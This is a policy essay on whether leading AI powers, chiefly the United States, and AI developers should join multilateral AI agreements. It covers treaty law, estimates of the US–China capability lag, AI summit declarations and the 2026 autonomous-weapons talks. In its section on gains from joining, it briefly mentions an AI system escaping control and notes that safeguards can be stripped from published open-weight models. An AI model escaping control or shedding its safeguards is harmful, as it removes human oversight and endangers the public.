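# Whether Leading AI States and Developers Should Join Multilateral AI Agreements

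## What joining an agreement means for a power that is ahead

A multilateral AI agreement is a set of rules on building or using artificial intelligence that several governments accept together. The rules can be as loose as a list of shared principles or as strict as a limit on the size of the systems anyone may train. A leading power is a state with a large advantage in what the agreement would regulate. Joining poses a particular problem for such a state because it has the most to give up but may also have the most to protect.

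The United States is ahead in AI at the end of 2026. Suppose its government received a proposal like the one in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), under which the NATO countries and China would accept a common ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI model. American companies would probably hit the ceiling first, because they have far more computing power than Chinese ones. China would also promise to respect the ceiling, but might not. Finke assumes that no government could shut down another's data centres, so a government's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

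At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump would not go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, and he put the American lead at a year or more. Whether being ahead is a good reason to refuse an agreement depends partly on what joining would commit the United States to and partly on whether the lead is as long as he thinks.

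### Degrees of commitment

The least binding way to join an agreement is to endorse a political declaration. This creates no legal duties, though a government that later ignores the declaration may look bad. Most international AI texts so far are of this kind.

Signing a treaty goes further. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty does not have to carry out its provisions, but must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state can remain in this position for decades. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in 1970 and has never ratified it.

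A state that has signed a treaty takes on its legal duties by ratifying it. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so a rival that makes concessions in return for an American signature has to consider that the Senate may refuse.

A state can also ratify with reservations, which exclude or change particular provisions for that state alone. A leading power might accept a duty to report large training runs, for example, but exempt its military systems. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Other parties can object, and a reservation also releases them from the same provision in their dealings with the state that made it.

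The deepest commitment is to let outsiders check compliance. Verification is how parties make sure that the others keep an agreement, and inspection is its most intrusive form. Finke points to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, giving it more control than any international body had previously held by voluntary agreement. Finke attributes this to governments' belief that nuclear war could destroy them. If that is right, a leading power's willingness to admit AI inspectors will depend a good deal on how dangerous its leaders think AI is, whatever the agreement offers in return.

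How easily a state can leave an agreement matters almost as much as how it joins. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally cannot leave on its own, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, and Finke suggests that this exception might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems optimistic, because the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee that one.

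A leading power would therefore want an explicit exit clause. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about that long to build, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. That would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements. But a notice period doesn't help if a rival defects in secret, breaking the agreement while others keep it.

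Leading developers are the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. As companies, they cannot join treaties between states, but a treaty can bind them through the national laws that implement it. They can also make voluntary commitments.

### Rules that reach a state outside the treaty

A treaty does not by itself create duties for a non-party, meaning a state that has not become legally bound by it, but customary law can. Customary law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and regard them as law. If enough states treat a treaty's rule this way, it can also bind non-parties, except, on the usual view, a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. American governments, for instance, accept much of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as customary law, although the United States has not ratified it.

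In 1986 the United States also lost a case on this ground, when the International Court of Justice ruled that it had acted unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting armed rebels there. An American reservation prevented the court from applying the United Nations Charter directly, so the judges relied on the customary rules against force and intervention. The United States rejected the judgment and paid no compensation. A leading power that stays outside a treaty can therefore still break international law, even if no one can make it comply.

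Limits on AI are even less likely to become customary law. States have no settled practice of limiting what they train, and endorsing declarations does not establish one. The court has also held, in a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, that when a treaty rule becomes custom quickly, the states whose interests it specially affects must be among those that practice it. For limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), those states would surely include the United States and China. It is hard to see such a limit becoming customary law while both of them reject it.

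A leading power can influence a treaty long before it decides whether to join. Many disarmament negotiations work by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. Negotiators therefore tend to soften a draft in advance to keep a powerful state from blocking it. That state can then decline to join, leaving the others with a text that it helped to weaken. The United States spent years bargaining at the UN conference on the law of the sea, which sought consensus, and then voted against the finished convention in 1982.

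The veto has limits, because the other states can take the treaty to another forum. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopts resolutions by vote, and it was approved there. A leading power can count on its veto only while the other states prefer a weaker treaty that includes it to a stronger one that doesn't.

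### Who leads, and by how much

Analysts usually measure a lead in AI by the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capability. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. It also quoted an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser.

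These figures agree partly because they share data. Finke's scenario takes its seven-month lead from an Epoch AI index, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, drew on the same index to estimate a lead of about six and a half months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) provides a more independent check. It ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind.

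CAISI measures a model's lag in months by finding earlier American models with a similar ability score. It models the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model one ability score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

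The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. It scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but 44% to 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, also found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

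Other estimates measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use this lag as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. The stand-in is imperfect because some strong Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in early 2026. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, got 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported in September.

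The gap looks wider in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were four months behind on short exercises and up to seven months behind on long simulated attacks. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. By October the figure was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

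The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since the release of the first closed model that matched its score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his finding that the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. Neither model had changed, but the count rises daily until the next open release. The lag may also be growing for other reasons. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that it could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and to distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output.

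The well-known estimate that the gap is only 2.7% comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. A 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is informative about everyday chat but much less so about the hardest tasks.

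Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," but in the remarks CBS News quoted, he did not say how he measured it. The closest published figure is based on compute rather than test results. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress calculated that the American advantage in training compute, about sixteenfold, would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers roughly half of it. Unreleased models could also make the true lead longer than tests of public models show. Still, those tests suggest a gap of about six to eight months between the two countries, and three to seven months for open-weight models. A gap of a year has occurred since 2023, but it is not typical.

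Formal models of an AI race differ on whether a lead of six to eight months is large, depending on their assumptions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a bigger lead is always better.

A company's lead is also smaller than its country's. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between them. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its American competitors would be the first to pass it.

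### What a leader stands to lose and to gain

A leading power that joins can lose three things. The most obvious is **freedom of action**, since it can no longer build or deploy whatever it likes. A declaration restricts this freedom only slightly, but a ratified ceiling would restrict it heavily and would constrain the leader at once, while a rival still below the ceiling could keep advancing. Finke expects governments to care about this freedom more in AI than in other areas, because their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change quickly.

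The leader can also lose **secrets** by joining. To show that a training run stays below a ceiling, a company may have to reveal something about its chips, data centres or methods, and what inspectors learn could reach a competitor. The leader risks more than its rivals do because it has more worth stealing. If distillation really lets a rival close half of a 13-month lead, the rival can gain about six months from a model's outputs alone, without any inspection.

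And it can lose **time** if it holds back while a rival does not. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as arguing that democracies can slow down unilaterally only by as much as they lead. If American companies stood still and Chinese ones secretly kept up their usual pace, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. Withdrawing from the agreement would leave the leader free to act again, but it would not recover the lost months.

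But joining could also benefit the leader in four ways. The first is **restraint by rivals**, who accept limits they would otherwise ignore. If the limits hold, the leader may even be able to use the agreement to stop others from closing the gap. Rivals can see this too, which gives them a reason to cheat or refuse to join.

Another is **influence over the rules**. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it, but as an argument for staying ahead. A consensus rule also gives a powerful state much of this influence before it joins an agreement. Membership matters more once the agreement is in place. Finke proposes that a new organisation should decide when the limits may be relaxed, and a state outside the agreement could hardly expect a say in that decision.

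**Acceptance by others** means that other governments are willing to treat the leader's position as legitimate, and so to buy its systems, host its data centres and support its export controls. Its value depends on how much the leader still needs those governments. Finke notes that a good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI keep trading profitably with states that lack it, but is uncertain whether they will.

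The last gain is **less shared danger**. An AI system that escapes control, or one that helps someone make a biological weapon, could harm the leading power no matter who built it. A lead gives only brief protection. If Chinese models match American ones after about half a year, their dangerous abilities do too. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and AISI points out that people can strip the safeguards from a published model and that nobody can recall the copies. A leading power could therefore value a limit even if its rival gained just as much from it.

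## What the leading AI powers have signed and refused

Since early 2023, the United States and China have had to take a position on more than a dozen international texts about AI. Almost all are political declarations, but both governments have still refused several, and neither has accepted a binding limit on its own AI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but each government remained free to decide how to respond.

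Governments sought more definite commitments at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe, and 16 companies made their own pledges. The United States endorsed the ministers' statement, which was still non-binding, but China did not.

China and the United States reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. France proposed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which called for more open technology, wider access in poorer countries and a smaller environmental impact. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed it. The United States and Britain refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The Paris text was no more binding than the Bletchley one, but the American government had changed, as Donald Trump had returned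 to office three weeks before the summit.

The Trump administration does endorse some texts that other governments write. The United States and China were among more than 80 countries that endorsed India's declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration consisted mostly of general aims and voluntary projects.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must make sure public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For all other companies, a party can either apply the treaty's rules or take its own measures. The United States, which helped draft the treaty as an observer, had pressed for this choice. The treaty does not cover national defence,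 and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on the day it opened for signature, but the United States has not ratified it. Ratification would not restrict how capable a model American companies may build. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. China took no part in the drafting and would need an invitation to join, so its absence is weak evidence of what it wants.

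### The United Nations and China's proposals

In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March, encouraged "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese one, in July, asked richer countries to help poorer ones build their AI capacity.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up two permanent bodies that deal only with civilian AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the effects and risks of AI but may not prescribe policy, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and others exchange views. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote but later opposed the new bodies. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

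In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also called for a new World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, and published an action plan for global AI governance. The plan supports a central role for the UN, shared computing infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. It mentions risk assessment and testing only in general terms.

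These proposals would require very little of China, since they contain no ceiling on training and no inspections. An earlier initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" in AI, a fairly clear reference to American restrictions on chip exports. A body working on these principles would ask the leading power to share its technology and give up its main means of slowing a rival, while asking much less of China.

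In June 2026, US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed AI governance through both the UN and the "so-called" World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to use the technology responsibly. The United States also launched its own, more detailed declaration at the summit. More than 50 states have joined it, but China has not.

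At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action". It was still non-binding but more specific, and affirmed, among other things, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China declined. But two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so that idea was probably not why China declined to endorse the Seoul text.

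Neither power endorsed the text of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Asia Financial reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present did. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The text set out 20 non-binding principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. Governments would also share information on how they oversee military AI, but only where national security allowed it.

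Those are mild demands, and attendees gave two explanations for the poor result. Some said that tension between the United States and its European allies made countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. That could explain why a government would refuse binding rules, but it explains much less well why one would refuse principles it was free to ignore.

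### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia, and they decide by consensus. They last banned a new kind of weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people.

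In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva for a review conference, held every five years. A group of experts had spent three years preparing for it. On September 4, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition might stop the experts from agreeing on a text, but they adopted one that day, as their chair later told a United Nations committee. The text described the weapons and affirmed that obeying the laws of war requires human control and judgment. Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

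Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to start formal negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. On October 22, a group of 50 states asked for 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing The Guardian. The usual proposal is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says already has broad support. By November, about 100 states backed binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

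Russia obstructed the conference from the first morning. It objected to the agenda and to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and the chair had to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates moved to informal talks behind closed doors. The United States then proposed five more years of discussion, limited to optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

The delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. Until 2028, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the laws of war, and then report back. Delegates argued for hours over that verb. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had rejected "negotiate". He expects the talks to clarify which weapons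 the laws of war already prohibit and which states could regulate.

Supporters of a treaty therefore got a deadline and a recognised aim of producing some kind of text. The mandate doesn't guarantee that the text will be legally binding or that states will adopt it, and it doesn't restrict any weapon in the meantime. The experts must also work by consensus, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) notes, so Russia or the United States can still block the result. In The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, one diplomat took some comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility". Others suggest leaving the CCW and writing a treaty without the holdouts.

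### Who blocked the treaty

Accounts of the week differ on who was responsible. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that one diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation, evidently Russia's, was actively opposing negotiations. In the same report, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Campaigners blamed both Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and Reuters grouped Israel with those two countries.

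*„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, published by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Guardian account that is more favorable to the Americans. In it, diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but credited the American delegates with looking for a consensus. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats gave a longer list of states that resisted binding rules: the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel.

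The positions of France and Germany are the least clear. Both had joined the October call for a strict mandate. In Geneva, according to Stanciuc, France proposed a text with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Antena 3 goes further and lists both among the countries that opposed new binding law. They may have softened their demands during the week to get any agreement at all. Even Brazil and Austria softened theirs in the final hours.

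These accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish obstructing a conference from opposing a treaty. Russia did most of the obstructing, but several governments shared its opposition to binding rules and could rely on its veto. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have used its own veto, but its proposal for five years of talks about optional guidelines suggests that it would at least have resisted a treaty for as long as it could.

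China appeared more cooperative that week, since Antena 3 names it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. How much that position would commit China to depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems. Among other traits, such a weapon would have to operate without any human involvement from start to finish and be impossible to switch off once running. Few militaries would want a weapon like that, so China could accept the ban and still build most of the systems that worry campaigners. China also risked fairly little by supporting a protocol while Russia was certain to object.

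### What the United States joined or led

The United States has been much more willing to join agreements that it wrote. In September 2026, it presented the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines for regulating new technologies, at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators, consider what is lost when a useful product arrives late, and work with companies on vetting new technology.

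Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that every G20 member, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles, Business Standard reported. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had said the day before that China had signed. He did not give reporters a copy of the text, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*.

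The unanimity shows how little the principles demand. The EU, itself a G20 member, had already created an AI Office to enforce its AI law, and China has had special rules for generative AI since 2023, yet neither had to repeal anything. Even so, the United States gained an international text favouring light regulation, which it can cite when objecting to stricter laws abroad. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, in mid-December 2026.

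Pax Silica is a narrower partnership, which the United States launched in December 2025 with allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. China is not a member, and the partnership aims partly to reduce its members' dependence on Chinese suppliers. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which treats AI mainly as a source of growth. More than 20 countries support the declaration, according to Prokerala. This kind of agreement appeals to a leading power because it gathers suppliers and customers around American technology without restricting American developers.

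The agreements with China come closest to dealing with danger. The talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in Washington are meant to cover the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore stay silent about an accident without breaking any stated rule.

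The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, while the delegates in Geneva were still arguing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then referring only to "major" military actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version, but probably not the second if a human had ordered the operation.

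Either version covers more than the 2024 agreement in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons, and is close to the principle that most states in Geneva wanted to write into law. American delegates there mentioned the two presidents' discussion of human control, according to Antena 3, but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead, and that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. That same week, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

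### What separates the texts they joined from those they refused

The table lists the main texts that were open to many states. Only the Council of Europe convention is binding.

| Date | Text | Proposed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Hague call on military AI | Netherlands | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Britain | Endorsed | Endorsed |
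| May 2024 | Seoul statement on AI safety | South Korea and Britain | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe | Signed, not ratified | Took no part |
| Sept 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | South Korea | Endorsed | Declined |
| Feb 2025 | Paris declaration | France | Refused | Endorsed |
| Feb 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel | UN | Voted against | Voted in favour |
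| Feb 2026 | A Coruña principles on military AI | Spain | Declined | Declined |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | India | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Sept 2026 | Carolina Principles | United States | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2026 | Mandate on autonomous weapons | CCW parties | Accepted a weakened text | Accepted |

Nearly everything the two powers refused to sign was non-binding, so their avoidance of binding limits only partly explains their refusals. A government that cared only about its legal freedom of action could have signed the Paris declaration and the A Coruña principles, because neither would have restricted that freedom.

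Who wrote the text matters more, at least for the United States under Trump. His administration has promoted its own texts and refused most others, with New Delhi as the main exception. China is less particular about authorship and has endorsed declarations that Britain, France, India and even the United States proposed.

China prefers the UN, where many developing countries share its interest in wider access to technology, while the United States prefers groups that it hosts or chooses, and direct talks with Beijing. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which would use the G20 in 2027 to seek commitments on human control, will need the support of both countries.

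Whether China refuses an agreement depends mostly on its subject and level of detail. China accepts broad statements about civilian AI but has grown more reluctant as the texts became more specific, and it has not joined a multilateral declaration on military AI since the Hague summit. China and the United States both endorsed the text from the first military AI summit, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Both countries may have stopped endorsing the texts because the demands grew, but the American government also changed between the second and third summits, so greater detail may not be why the United States declined.

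That change of government is also a reason to doubt that the American lead in AI explains American policy. The United States was ahead throughout these years, yet it signed under Biden the same kinds of text that it refused under Trump. Its lead may have made refusing easier without making it inevitable. This record is less useful for predicting how either power would respond to a real limit, because none of these texts would have capped the size or capability of the models that their companies may train.

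## The case for staying out

Americans who want their country to stay out of AI agreements usually point first to its lead in AI. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," Trump told reporters at the Washington summit in September 2026, according to CBS News. He had just agreed to discuss AI incidents with Xi, but he ruled out slowing down.

Policy writers had already been making a fuller case for more than a year. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, called dialogue on AI safety wise but thought the United States would be foolish to "tie its own hands" with binding limits. In 2026, shortly before another Trump–Xi summit, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* similarly advised talking without signing anything, because useful talks can drift into binding constraints. Thierer works at R Street, a free-market think tank, so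 the two pieces are not quite independent.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral AI frameworks "a diversion at best" and want Washington to act alone by denying China advanced chips and other inputs.

American officials have grown blunter. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) still wanted international regimes, as long as they fostered AI and did not strangle it. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that he described the United States as the leader and saw no reason for it to pause or accept new global structures.

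### Whether rivals would cheat

The most common argument is that a treaty limiting both the United States and China could restrain only the United States. American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing wants AI arms control partly for this reason. They point to trade agreements under which, they say, China took the benefits and used state power to block enforcement.

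China may not want a limit on training. David Sacks said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), and China's proposals contain no such limit. If China expected to gain by cheating on one, it would presumably have proposed it.

The legal difference is real, but Congress could reduce the disadvantage it creates. A limit on private companies would probably need an act of Congress to take effect, and that act could suspend the limit if the president found China in breach, though detecting a breach in time would be harder than writing that provision.

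R Street illustrates secret cheating with the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s it set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide an expansion. By the late 1980s the programme employed roughly 60,000 people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. In 1979 anthrax spores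 escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

R Street adds that South Africa and Iraq cheated too. Iraq is a weaker example because it had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, after building its weapons.

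It is harder to show that the United States lost anything by complying. It had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, so joining took away little more than its freedom to reverse that decision. The convention lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the United States stayed in after learning of the Soviet programme, so it evidently did not want the weapons back. The Soviet programme did endanger Americans, but it was older than the convention and would probably have continued without it.

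The convention may also have given the United States a false sense of security. R Street goes too far in claiming that the complying states never saw the cheating coming, because American officials publicly questioned Moscow about Sverdlovsk in 1980. Dodge and Hochberg argue more generally that a country that obeys an arms ban stops learning about the banned weapons, while a cheater keeps learning. This matters less for the convention, which permits defensive research, but a strict limit on AI training could leave the United States less able to defend itself against models that only a cheater had built.

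A secret AI programme could therefore hurt a complying leader much more than the Soviet one did, because the United States would be giving up something it wants. Trump appears to think better technology could solve the problem of checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. In September 2025 he promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the convention, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

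Dodge and Hochberg's own examples include the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. An agreement can fail even when cheating is easy to detect.

These cases are a good argument against particular kinds of agreement, but some opponents claim much more. McBride and Thierer write that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations." Dodge and Hochberg say the likelihood that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies is "essentially zero." Yet the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, with American inspectors there to check. Russia eventually broke that treaty as well, but inspection helped to bind an illiberal rival for many years.

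R Street makes a narrower argument, attributing past failures to the difficulty of verification and the minor consequences of defecting. This is a reason to refuse only agreements with those faults. Sacks objected on similar grounds, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify." If he is right that nobody can verify any promise about AI, R Street's argument rules out every binding agreement too. Much of the case for staying out therefore depends on whether verification is possible.

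### Whether a limit helps the country behind

Even if everyone obeyed a common limit, it would stop American companies first. Dodge and Hochberg think China understands this and wants limits partly because it is behind in AI models and chips. McBride and Thierer fear rivals would use an American limit to catch up or even take the lead, and R Street agrees.

The argument works for a common ceiling, but an agreement could instead slow both countries equally. Amodei has described a "speed limit on the rate of AI progress" as a long-term goal, though he told CBS it would probably be very difficult. If China needed seven months to match today's best American models and both countries then halved their pace, China would need 14 months. The gap in capability would be the same, but the American lead in time would have doubled.

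An agreement can also set limits that preserve the leader's advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this, although R Street cites it as a warning against signing.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. The American government invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington in November 1921. On the opening day, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. The United States therefore proposed the main terms of the treaty itself, rather than drifting into it through dialogue.

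The five powers agreed to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to keep later ones below 35,000 tons. They also accepted limits on the total tonnage of their fleets:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Share of American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
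| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
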